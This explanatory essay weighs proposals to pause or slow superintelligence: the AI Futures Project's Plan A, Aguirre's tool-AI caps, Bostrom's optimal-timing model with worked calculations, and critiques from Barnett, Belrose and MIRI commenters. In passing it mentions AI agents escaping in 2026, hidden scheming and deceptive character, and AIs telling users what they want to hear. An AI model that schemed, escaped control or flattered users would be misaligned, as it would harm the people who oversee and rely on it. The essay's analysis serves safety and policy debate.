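Plan A, the slowdown that Kokotajlo, Larsen and four co-authors proposed in July 2026, would keep ordinary researchers but give them a large AI workforce. *AI 2040* is a story, told year by year, about a world that follows the authors' advice. They offer it as a recommendation and don't expect it to come true. In the story the deal arrives only just in time, since companies would otherwise have built superintelligence in 2030. A Japanese summary, ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* (2026), gives the sequence:

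- In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop developing new models. People go on using the existing ones.
- By 2030 most of the world's countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development.
- From 2030 to 2035 AI spreads through the economy, but the consortium holds its abilities to the level of the best human experts.
- From 2035 to 2039 the ceiling stays in place while researchers perfect ways of training AIs to be honest and altruistic, and of checking that the training worked.
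- From 2040 the consortium relaxes the rules, provided the checks hold up. AIs then vet each new generation of AI on the way to superintelligence.

In the plan's scenario, AI has replaced about 85% of human labour by 2035, and the US government uses its income from AI and robots to pay each American about a million dollars a year. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo said in Semafor's *View* (2026). Semafor's writer found the plan's politics a bit like a fairy tale.

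Besides enforcing the ceiling, governments would have to make companies publish all their AI research. Kokotajlo told Axios that this meant everything except the model weights, the trained numbers that make up the finished system, so that outsiders could check a company's work. Dozens of companies around the world could then catch up with the leaders. Governments would also spread computing power and robot production across other countries, so that no single company or state ended up with the world's only superintelligence. Under an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction, they would deliberately leave their data centres open to attack by one another, so that a government caught breaking the deal would risk losing its chips.

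In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader complained that Plan A ignores better learning algorithms. Another participant called this overstated, because progress under the plan comes mostly from larger training runs and the consortium deliberately holds back better algorithms. Compulsory publication should also slow algorithmic progress, since companies have less reason to look for discoveries they must give away, though somebody objected that being first would still be an advantage. The first reader wanted legal penalties for spreading new AI research, but a co-author of the plan replied that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge how risky AI was.

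A different participant doubted that regulators could police algorithms at all, and described what might happen if they tried. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and its AI becomes slightly smarter in a way that the standard tests miss. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they were worried about an ocean data centre harming fish. By the time it makes any progress with its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it. This participant didn't think such a system could slow progress by more than a factor of two, and had much more faith in governments' ability to control chips and chip factories, which are physical objects. The scenario is exaggerated but partly realistic, and the plan depends on many such agencies spending ten years noticing small improvements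 and agreeing to reverse them.

### Why its authors think a decade is enough

Kokotajlo is optimistic about alignment, but not about how much time a race would leave for it. He once asked an audience of about a hundred people, some 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead of its rivals the first company to automate its own research would be, and how much of that lead it would give up to proceed more safely. The typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, according to the Hungarian site Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). A show of hands is weak evidence, but many in the audience were in a position to know. If they are right, the company would voluntarily give up only one month, whereas the delay in the scenario lasts ten years, from 2030 to 2040.

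In a race, AI speeds up capability research and alignment research together. During the decade under the ceiling, expert-level AIs could work on alignment for years while their own abilities stayed the same. One author said in the discussion that many people would have access to such AIs for a long time and would hopefully make progress with them. Yudkowsky and Soares would again object that nobody could check the AIs' answers. The plan depends on how well AIs do this research, which is partly an empirical question.

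The authors don't assume that a thirty-year delay would be better than a ten-year one, because they expect the deal to fall apart eventually and the race to resume. So they would slow AI only enough for alignment research to get ahead. One participant argued that people would gain much less from the deal if they neither advanced AI nor used it much during that time.

*AI 2040* also sketches a longer shutdown, Plan S, which one author acknowledged might be better than Plan A. A participant suggested destroying a large share of the world's AI chips, along with the factories and specialised machines that print them, so that a shutdown could outlast the treaty. If the deal collapsed, companies would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, giving governments time to revive it. An author thought the proposal was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. A hidden stock of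 100,000 chips might be decisive in a world without data centres, though it gives its owner little advantage in a world full of them.

The authors' estimate of the danger helps explain why they will settle for a decade. Qubit reports that they put the chance of misaligned AI causing human extinction at 10 to 30%, whereas Yudkowsky expects extinction if the race continues. Expecting a lot from ten careful years makes sense if one thinks alignment is merely hard, but not if one thinks the field hasn't properly started.

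### What Plan A's authors think of enhancement

A reader asked why Plan S left out human enhancement when it had decades to work with. The author who replied thought enhancement less important than its supporters do, and saw it as one of several ways to make the world readier for superintelligence in a few decades, along with better public reasoning, reliable lie detectors and a rule that developers must prove their systems safe. The author also thought enhancement could make matters worse. The "superbabies" might race to build superintelligence and get there faster because they were smarter. A brain implant might drive people slightly insane, and a million users might be building superintelligence in their basements before scientists had a safer version. The author also admitted being somewhat reluctant to discuss enhancement because the subject annoys people.

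The reader answered that the alternatives were obviously weaker, except possibly better public reasoning, which probably required enhancement anyway. The reader argued that humanity should improve its judgement before deciding about superintelligence, just as nobody should make an important, irreversible decision while drunk or tired. Enhancement, the reader said, was what people would do differently with more time. The author's last objection was that intelligence and racing seem to go together today, since many people at OpenAI and Anthropic have very high IQs. That is a fair objection to enhancing people during a race, but the reader proposed doing it during an enforced shutdown.

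Human enhancement would probably come too late to help during Plan A's slowdown. An embryo edited in 2030 would be nine or ten years old in 2040, so the slowdown would end before germline enhancement produced any researchers. Only enhancing adults could help in time, and the authors don't expect it to. One of them doubted that brain-computer interfaces would raise intelligence by three or four standard deviations, and said that if they could, the scenario would probably have been different.

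In the story, people begin to transfer control of infrastructure and the military to AIs in 2040. An author wrote that by this stage people should mostly be handing off to AIs, which would settle the remaining philosophical questions about the future. The author conceded that making AIs good enough at philosophy might be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. Wei Dai's worry about bad aims applies strongly here, since the AIs would by then be choosing many of the aims.

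One advantage Plan A has over its rivals is its detail. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, says that nobody has publicly worked out any other proposal as a scenario in nearly as much depth. The proposals he links to include Yudkowsky's TIME article. If he is right, nobody has published a year-by-year account of how a halt would hold while a generation of enhanced children grew up.

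### Specialised tools and no superhuman general AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter of March 2023, wants to prevent roughly this outcome, an economy in which AI does 85% of the work. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he defines AGI by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. Most existing systems lack at least one. A chess program plays better than any human but does nothing else, and a chatbot can discuss anything but needs constant oversight. Aguirre would keep such systems, which he calls Tool AI, and make them much more powerful. He would have governments prohibit systems that combine all three properties, because they would let companies replace people wholesale.

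He wants governments to count the computation used to train and run AI, and to set hard caps on both. The cap on training limits how capable a system can be, and the cap on running it limits its speed. Few companies make the specialised chips, so governments could have the limits built into the hardware. Developers who combined all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Makers of more limited systems would be protected from that rule.

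Aguirre's case would largely hold even if alignment were solved. If a company built a superintelligence that did exactly what its owners wanted, a few firms could still absorb most of the economy and much of the power of governments, and a state might go to war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. Aguirre also objects to superhuman general AI as such, because he regards it as a second intelligent species that would eventually replace humanity, even if it treated people well.

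A dispute in late 2026 over "handoverism", the idea that people should eventually let AIs take charge, also supports his position. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that the suggested alternatives are either worse or too unstable to last. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, for example, wants to keep humans in control by having aligned AIs watch and outpace misaligned ones. Mowshowitz replies that this would need a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. The only alternative Mowshowitz considers no worse than a handover is not building superintelligence. If he is right, Plan A's careful decade leads to a better-prepared handover, which many people don't want at all.

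Aguirre's proposal depends on a boundary between tools and autonomous systems, but a highly capable general chatbot stops being just a tool once somebody gives it a goal, access to a computer and permission to act. Aguirre noted that companies were putting vast resources into autonomy in 2025. A limit on training wouldn't stop a customer from adding autonomy afterwards, so governments would have to police what people did with finished systems.

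Aguirre would keep AGI off limits until humanity has the scientific understanding and governance to build it safely, and even then he would leave the choice to humanity as a whole. His summary mentions enhancement only as a precedent, listing human bioengineering and eugenics with nuclear technology and space weapons as areas where societies have set limits. This implies that people can decline AGI too. A government that allowed the engineering of human intelligence in order to keep AI out would weaken that precedent. Supporters of enhancement can reply that enhanced people are still people, so the future would stay human. Benson-Tilsen would add that more brainpower would bring the understanding and governance Aguirre asks for sooner.

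Others go further and say that humanity should accept its present limits. The environmental writer Bill McKibben argued in *Enough* (2003) against both genetically engineering children and building machines that might supersede people. Someone who holds this view can accept that enhancement would work and still oppose it, because parents would be choosing minds for children who had no say, and a small engineered group might then decide whether everyone else had to live alongside a superintelligence. Specialised tools could still cure diseases. This position requires a ban that holds in every country and every generation.

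### How each restriction would end

| Who wants it | What they would restrict | What would end it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barten and Meindertsma | Models beyond GPT-4 | A decisive solution to alignment, and answers on values and side effects | Regulators |
| Plan A's authors | AI above the level of top human experts | Reliable ways to train honest AIs and to check them | The consortium, with help from AIs |
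| Aguirre | AI that is autonomous, general and highly intelligent at once | The science and governance to build it safely | Humanity as a whole |
| People who accept present limits | The same AI, and engineered people | Nothing | Nobody |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | All more capable general AI | A design that enhanced researchers know to be sound | Governments, on the researchers' word |

Bensinger is missing because he describes what the pause is for without setting a test for lifting it.

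A regulator would find the standard "decisively solved" hard to apply. If ordinary researchers disagreed about whether they had solved alignment, she would have no obvious way to choose between them, and a few confident experts backed by an impatient industry might be enough to sway her. Plan A would give her years of experience with expert-level AIs, but none with the superintelligence she was about to permit. The treaty's own designers also expect it to fail, so if the methods weren't ready in 2039, she might approve them anyway for fear that the next government would stop checking. Enhanced researchers would at least have a record of being right on other hard questions, though they would take much longer to arrive.

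The conditions for ending a halt would also be met at different times. Suppose a team produced a design for superintelligence, and everyone agreed that it would do what its makers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares would have what they wanted from the halt. Barten and Meindertsma would still ask whose intentions it served. Aguirre would want humanity to decide whether to build it, which could take longer than the research.

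## The case against a halt lasting decades

About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. At that rate, about 2.2 billion people would die during a 35-year halt, which is roughly long enough to develop enhancement, raise the enhanced children and let them do some research.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs those deaths against the risk of extinction. He was among the first scholars to take that risk seriously, and he now argues that people alive today should accept a good deal of it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide when to have surgery. The surgery might be fatal, but without it the disease certainly will be. In a footnote he describes the enhanced researchers that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for as a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses".

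Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He doesn't claim this is the right view overall, and he says the results don't by themselves support any policy.

### Bostrom's model

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left without it. He supposes that superintelligence could lead to medicine that holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability p of killing everyone at once, expected life after launching is (1 − p) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as p is below about 97%.

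The general condition for launching is:

p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the risk with it (1/1,400), and q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of life without and with it. If life with superintelligence were twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life without improving its quality, the limit would fall to 33%.

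Few people in this debate want never to launch, so Bostrom's second model matters more. In it, safety research steadily reduces the risk, and the decision is how long to wait. If the risk today is p₀ and research shrinks it at a rate r, the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt). Expected life is then:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the average number of years people live during the wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. These are some of the best waiting times from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

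| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 99% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 58 years |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
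| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

The original table also has a column for a 95% risk. Its entry for a 1% yearly fall is 14.3 years, which looks like a mistake because the formula gives about 31 years.

Waiting makes little sense if research is very slow, because people die during the wait while the risk hardly changes. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough. Only a high risk that falls slowly justifies waiting for decades, and even then the best launch date comes long before the launch is safe. In the case with a 36-year wait, the risk at launch is still about 69%. By then, another year of research would save fewer lives than would be lost to ordinary deaths during that year.

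These long waits are also the least stable results. Bostrom tries a version in which people value each future year 3% less than the one before, and another that also makes life after the launch twice as good and gives extra years diminishing value. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 36 years without these changes, 97 in the first version and 50 in the second. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait stays between 14 and 18 years. The best wait therefore depends much more on these assumptions if alignment research is as slow as Yudkowsky and Soares believe than if it is going well.

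In Bostrom's preferred version, safety research goes fairly slowly until AGI exists, then gets a "safety windfall" because researchers can study the real system. He assumes that the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5 or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. In eight such scenarios, the best pause after reaching AGI is never longer than 6.3 years. His motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means that developers should get to AGI quickly and pause just before they release it.

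### A 35-year halt in the model

Bostrom doesn't calculate the value of a halt for enhancement, so the example here and its variations are this reference's own arithmetic, using his formula. In the example, a 35-year halt cuts the risk to 10%, and people die at a constant rate of 1/40 a year in the meantime.

- The chance that a person now alive survives the wait is e^(−35/40), or about 42%.
- The average person lives about 23 years during the halt.
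- The launch adds 0.417 × 0.9 × 1,400, or about 525 years.
- Expected life is therefore about 549 years.

If p is the present risk, launching today is worth (1 − p) × 1,400 years, so it is better than a halt for people now alive if p is below about 61%. Even if the risk fell to zero by the end of the halt, the threshold would still be about 57%, since most of the loss comes from people who die waiting.

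This calculation doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares. If the present risk is 99%, launching now gives people an expected 14 years of life, against 549 with the halt. They would need to change Bostrom's estimate of the risk, but not his ethics. Plan A puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 30%, which would make a 35-year halt much too long on this calculation. A ten-year delay would also beat the 35-year halt if it brought the risk below about 50%.

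However, the assumption of constant mortality makes waiting look worse than it is. It has 2.5% of people dying every year from the start. In reality 170,000 deaths a day come to less than 1% of the world's population a year, because most people die old. Even allowing for an ageing population, perhaps two thirds of the people now alive would survive a 35-year halt, and the limit would then fall to about 38%. The average also hides a sharp conflict between the generations:

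| Who is waiting | Chance of surviving 35 years | Launching now is better if the present risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| Average person, constant mortality | 42% | 61% |
| Average person, rough guess from actual deaths | 67% | 38% |
| Healthy 20-year-old | 95% | 12% |
| 70-year-old | Almost none | 99% |

Bostrom thinks that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Governments have another reason to hurry if they give extra weight to people who are worse off, as many philosophers think they should. He admits that old people may prefer to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, though grandchildren may also want to hurry to help their grandparents.

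Waiting would also do less harm if people lived longer without superintelligence. Under constant mortality, doubling the average remaining life to 80 years would cut the limit in the example from 61% to about 40%. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, an online forum, one participant argued that smarter humans could extend lives as well as solve alignment, and that this was better than rushing. Bostrom agreed that longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said that technical progress had been slow. He hoped AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and saw this as a reason to pause late.

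### The jump that the curve leaves out

In Bostrom's basic model, the risk falls smoothly from the first day. In the version with phases, progress comes in a burst soon after AGI arrives, then slows permanently. Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhancement to follow a different path, with decades of little progress and then a large jump when much better researchers start work. Neither version of the model allows for that.

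If the risk is 95% today and falls smoothly to 10% over 35 years, the best time to launch is after about 19 years, when the risk is 27% and expected life is about 642 years. If nearly all the progress instead comes in a jump at the end, the risk in year 19 is still 95%. Launching then gives an expected life of about 58 years, compared with 70 for launching today and 549 for waiting until the jump. With a late jump, the only launch dates that make sense are today and just after the jump.

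The jump may never come. People would then face the same 95% risk at the end of the halt, and their expected life, counted from today, would be about 53 years, compared with 70 if AI were launched now. If the jump does come, they can expect 549 years, so the halt is worthwhile if enhancement has more than about a 4% chance of working. But if the present risk is only 50%, launching today gives an expected 700 years, and people now alive lose by waiting even if the jump is certain. A person's view of the halt therefore depends mostly on how dangerous they think the present path is, and much less on the prospects for enhancement.

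### Counting future generations

LessWrong commenters objected most strongly that Bostrom's analysis left out people not yet born. One wrote that an analysis that ignores them will always favour gambling on long life for the present generation, whatever its mathematics. Others pointed out that people now alive care whether their children have happy lives and whether the world ends. Bostrom answered that theories are worth exploring one at a time, and that governments in practice do far more for present citizens than for future ones. His critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

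The example can show how much this matters. A future person doesn't die during the halt, and is lost only if the launch kills everyone. Let the whole future be worth some number of extra years of life to each person now alive:

| Value of the future, per person now alive | Launching now is better if the present risk is below |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% |
| 1,400 years | 35% |
| 14,000 years | 15% |
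| Unlimited | 10% |

The more weight we give the future, the less the deaths during the halt matter, until the comparison is only between the present risk and the 10% that remains after the halt. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, from this standpoint, even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

That holds only if nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of deploying superintelligence against the danger of living without its protection from bioweapons and nuclear weapons. In the model, the best time to deploy is when the safety gained by waiting another year has fallen to the level of that year's risk from other dangers. If those dangers had a 0.1% chance of wiping out humanity each year, the limit in the last row of the table would rise from 10% to about 13%. At 1% a year,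 it would rise to about 37%. Someone who cares mostly about the distant future can therefore oppose the halt only if they believe that the world without superintelligence is very dangerous or that AI is not very dangerous.

Another critic objected that 1,400 years of life after launch was an arbitrary number, and that a million would have made an immediate launch best in almost every case. That is true if the only choice is between launching now and never launching, but the number hardly changes how long it is best to wait. A longer life after launch increases the loss from dying while waiting and the loss from dying in a failed launch equally. A better objection is that some outcomes might be worse than death. For example, a few people could align a superintelligence to themselves and rule everyone else forever. Bostrom's model doesn't include such outcomes.

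### Barnett: a halt that never ends

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting and economics, made a different case in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI. He thought there was a 10 to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end, and he feared that campaigning for a pause would make this more likely. Governments might pass such a ban deliberately, impose rules so strict that nobody could meet them, or extend a temporary ban, as Germany did when its three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 became part of a general phase-out.

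Barnett thought a halt would naturally be extended. If companies have to prove that a system is safe, and the main worry is that it may hide its intentions, they might not succeed for decades. Bostrom adds that officials might keep putting off the launch, because if those in charge are never very old or very sick, they and their successors will always have a personal interest in waiting a few more decades.

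Soares's point that officials could recognise successful enhancement partly addresses Barnett's worry, because it gives the halt a visible milestone. But someone would still have to permit the launch of superintelligence afterwards, and by then people may have come to see it as unthinkable. Barnett's examples of moratoriums that became bans include the one on editing human embryos, which governments would have to lift for the enhancement plan to go ahead.

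Barnett's main argument concerns enforcement. Countries can't agree to abolish tax havens, and a country that broke an AI ban might gain far more than any tax haven does. Meanwhile, cheaper chips and better algorithms keep reducing the cost of training. Barnett expected that people would eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around a million dollars at the time. The draft treaty on the book's website sets its ceiling at the same number. If he is right, the treaty would eventually permit training human-level AI, and the halt would depend on governments' ability to stop research and lower the ceiling. He concluded that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state, and that the distrust and corruption it caused could outlast it.

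Supporters of a halt reply that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a world tyranny. The comparison is fair for the early years, because large data centres are easy to find, but weaker by year 30, when inspectors might be looking for a few ordinary computers running a better algorithm. Barnett accepted that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he found the arguments for expecting one too abstract. He pointed to GPT-4, which seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult.

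He also doubted that waiting would preserve what people value. If human values are so fragile that a small error in an AI would ruin the future, a very long delay could lose them too, because cultures change. This is a minor worry over 35 years, but a more serious one if some people are changing their brains during the halt.

### Belrose: alignment research needs current models

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) argued that nobody gets a complex system right on the first try, so researchers need to test an idea, see what goes wrong and correct it. A pause would limit them to testing ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align quite well.

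She argued that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and relied on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. She counted MIRI's programme among the failures of that period. Once researchers had large language models, they found how to turn them into helpful assistants by training on human ratings. She expected that progress would stall again in a pause and that plausible but false theories would become orthodoxy. She also thought AI was easier to align than people, because researchers can read and change every number in a network and because training would "almost surely" weaken any secret plan an AI had to kill its makers.

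The history supports a smaller claim than Belrose's. Theorists without real systems made little progress, and people with real systems learned to make them behave, but this doesn't show that the second group were solving the problem MIRI had failed to solve. Critics replied at the time that the training only taught a model to play a nicer character. Belrose answered that a model has internalised a goal if it keeps pursuing it in new situations, and that researchers know a fair amount about how networks carry over what they learn. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the new situation that matters is one in which the AI could take over, and nobody can safely test how it would behave then.

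All her evidence dates from 2023 or earlier. Bostrom has since built a similar idea, which he calls the safety windfall, into his model, but the 70% a year is an assumption, and neither of them measured how much a stronger model speeds up alignment research. Unlike her, he concludes that if researchers learn the most from the real system, a pause is most useful once they have it. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a pause is most dangerous then, because a system able to take over would already be running in a laboratory.

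The escapes of OpenAI's agents in 2026 count against her confidence in the training, but they also give her argument some support. People learned about this behaviour only because somebody had built the agents, and researchers confined to GPT-4 would have been much less likely to see it.

A halt that started now would harm research less than the one she opposed. If governments let researchers keep running the models of 2026, which are far stronger than GPT-4, they could spend the 35 years studying them. One of Bostrom's critics on LessWrong similarly argued that a pause in 2023 might have come too early but one in 2026 would not.

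Belrose also warned that developers could make a sudden leap when a pause ended, leaving researchers little time to correct mistakes. Chips double in performance for their price about every two and a half years, so AI would run 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty. At the same rate, it would run about 16,000 times faster after 35 years. Belrose was criticizing pauses that leave chip development alone, and the draft treaty from Yudkowsky and Soares restricts better AI chips for this reason. The treaty would have to hold back an industry that also serves games, phones and science until the enhanced children grew up.

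But she opposed even a successful worldwide ban. In the discussion after her post, she put the chance of extinction from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2%, and the chance that an effective global pause would lead to tyranny at roughly 30 to 40%. With those numbers, almost any long halt is a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the first figure above 90%, and a government could not use Bostrom's model to decide which estimate is right.

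## Could unenhanced researchers solve alignment if given enough time?

How much a long halt is worth depends on what researchers could do with it. People who doubt that ordinary researchers could solve alignment often run together three claims:

- Researchers won't solve alignment before somebody builds superintelligence.
- Researchers at today's level of ability wouldn't solve it even if they had decades.
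- Researchers at today's level of ability couldn't tell a real solution from a convincing mistake.

Someone who believes only that alignment research is unlikely to succeed in time has a reason to want a halt, but no reason to add enhancement. The main text of MIRI's 2024 update went no further than this, calling it very unlikely that the field would progress quickly enough. In the discussion below it, a person writing as a MIRI member was comfortable basing the case for government intervention on that claim, and would have been much less keen on intervention without it. This person also thought it was easier to show policymakers that alignment was unsolved, and that experts disagreed about how to solve it, than to show that a solution was generations away.

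Enhancement becomes relevant if ordinary people can't find a solution or can't recognise one, and recognition matters more. If people could recognise a solution but not invent one, they could have AIs write thousands of proposals and pick out a good one, much as a mathematician can check a proof she would never have found. If they couldn't recognise a solution, extra time and extra AIs wouldn't help them much.

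### MIRI's failed research and the alchemists

Yudkowsky and Soares worked on one serious attempt at alignment that failed. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares explained that since 2017 the institute's researchers had been seeking new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the automatic adjustment of weights that the whole industry uses to produce its models. They kept most of the work private, so outsiders could neither check it nor build on it. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, some of it on moving staff during the pandemic.

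Soares didn't know why the project had failed. He thought the cause might be poor execution, a flawed theory, or the difficulty of the subject. Only the last would be much evidence about how other researchers would do. He also said the team had lost hope partly because it was moving too slowly for a field with a deadline, which a halt would remove. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory, and some staff stayed on to try to rescue the work. So the episode is decent evidence that a small group couldn't solve the problem in time, but weak evidence about what a large field could do in 35 years.

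MIRI's experience also gives little evidence about whether researchers could tell a correct solution from a false one. In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointment with the concrete results, and a year later its leaders gave up on the project as their main effort. They had misjudged their prospects and corrected the mistake without a disaster forcing them to. But they never had a finished solution to evaluate, and it is much easier to notice that you have no solution than to notice that an impressive one is false.

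A commenter on the 2024 update, who had been arguing with MIRI about strategy since 2011, thought the institute had once been overconfident that it could quickly solve both AI and alignment, and was probably now overconfident that alignment was very hard. If so, MIRI's record supports the idea that clever people misjudge alignment research, but it also gives us less reason to trust MIRI's estimate of how hard alignment is.

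Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with alchemy has a similar problem. The alchemists did reliably fool themselves about making gold. But their successors worked out chemistry without becoming more intelligent, by weighing things carefully, publishing their methods and repeating one another's experiments. Goldsmiths had known how to test gold since antiquity, so people who bought an alchemist's metal didn't have to share his delusion. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that chemistry took centuries of failed experiments, and that alignment researchers have no comparable test for a superintelligence. This is a good answer, but it means that the missing test is part of the trouble, along with the alchemists' minds.

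### How little anyone has tried

The commenter who thought ten years might be enough to solve alignment also estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever worked on it directly with an original approach, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. If each had spent ten years on it, their total effort would be 100 to 200 years of work, which a hundred researchers would match within two years. The estimate dates from early 2024 and depends heavily on what counts as original, but even if it is too low by a factor of ten, the world has hardly tested what unenhanced researchers can do.

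The same commenter compared alignment with physics in the late nineteenth century. Physicists believed that light must travel through a medium, the ether, and spent decades looking for it. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity, but neither gave up the old picture of space and time, even after Einstein had published. A field where everyone shares a mistaken assumption can look hopelessly stuck when it only needs somebody to start from a different assumption, and it may then advance suddenly, as physics did in 1905.

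Either side can use this story. Einstein was an unenhanced human, and most physicists came to accept his view even though two of the best didn't. But the solution had to wait for an Einstein, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Physicists also had help from experiments. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the ether in 1887, and Einstein didn't explain why until 18 years later.

If the problem needs people like Einstein, the field could start by looking for them among people alive today. If IQ follows a normal distribution, about 260,000 people should have an IQ of 160 or above, and about 2,400 should reach 175. Almost none of them have worked on alignment. Another commenter on the MIRI update pointed out that students routinely spend five or six years on a bachelor's and a master's degree, and suggested that the field try a training programme of that length before giving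 up.

A participant in another discussion thought alignment was probably about as hard as other technical fields, and unsolved mainly because the field was only a few years old and had a small budget. Someone replied that developers can easily test whether an AI has become more capable, whereas alignment researchers, like philosophers, often can't tell whether they are making progress. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity can face problems that are beyond its best scientists. That is true, but it doesn't tell us whether alignment is one of them. The shortage of people and money is a reason to expect more progress during a halt, but a much weaker reason to expect researchers to know when they have finished.

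### Correcting overconfidence without raising intelligence

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2025 interview about enhancement, one participant asked why, if people's main failing is optimism, they couldn't build an organisation whose central rule was to be certain before acting. Whether this would work depends on what kind of mistakes people make.

In the example of 1,000 made-up alignment proposals, reviewers who wrongly accepted one bad proposal in ten ended up with a list of which only 8% would work. Suppose three panels of these reviewers instead judge every proposal separately, and only those that all three accept make the list. If the panels' mistakes are unrelated, the list will have about seven good proposals and one bad one, and 88% of it would work. Three panels of unenhanced reviewers would then be almost as good as one panel that wrongly accepts only one bad proposal in a thousand.

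But suppose that 5% of the bad proposals rest on a mistaken assumption that the whole field shares, so every panel accepts them. Each panel still accepts one bad proposal in ten overall, but the three together now pass about 50 bad proposals, and only 13% of the proposals they pass would work. Extra panels wouldn't help, because they would make the same mistake. Institutions can correct errors that differ from person to person, but correcting a shared error, like belief in the ether, takes an experiment or an unusual person.

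Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) think that alignment research is prone to shared errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much a test on a weak model reveals about a strong one. Another is combining evidence from studies that share assumptions. For example, ten papers might each suggest that the next AI isn't scheming, but if all ten relied on the same wrong theory of how an AI forms its character, together they would be worth little more than one. A reviewer who treated them as independent would be far too confident that the AI was safe.

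In their account, physics recovered from the ether because physicists could test their ideas and try again. This works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to check, and researchers can't rely on it in alignment, where they might be too optimistic and release a misaligned AI before anyone found the mistake. Delegating the research to AIs could make things worse. Developers train AIs to produce work that humans approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the ones humans are least likely to notice.

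Bowkis and colleagues list ways to improve human judgement. Institutions could choose and train reviewers more carefully, make AIs point out the steps on which a conclusion depends, and use the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds after seeing how the others answered. They expect this to be insufficient because human judgement is fundamentally limited. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the same view about alignment, but Bowkis and colleagues turn to better methods of training and checking AIs instead of human enhancement.

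Researchers could also measure how far such methods go. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts problems whose answers experts can check, to see which procedures help the non-experts most. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them. During a halt, governments could run trials like these for decades. The case for enhancement would be stronger if no procedure got reviewers much below one false acceptance in ten, and weaker if reviewers reached one in a thousand. Some doubt would remain even then, because the trials can't test for errors that everybody overlooks.

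Good management might matter more than a long halt. One writer on AI pauses guessed that good management could make safety research more than ten times faster than bad management, and would rather have one year under a trusted researcher than three under the average head of an AI laboratory. The writer assumed that AIs would do most of the research, so the hard part would be deciding which AIs to trust and understanding what they found. Someone replied that everyone would die when any fixed-length pause ended, so three years were worth three times as much as one, whoever was in charge.

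### What automated researchers achieved in 2026

If a test can decide whether a solution works, reviewers' judgement matters less. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used tests to direct AI researchers working on ten known kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, invading people's privacy, and telling users whatever they want to hear. The process for each was:

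1. Four AI agents read the research literature and write a shared survey.
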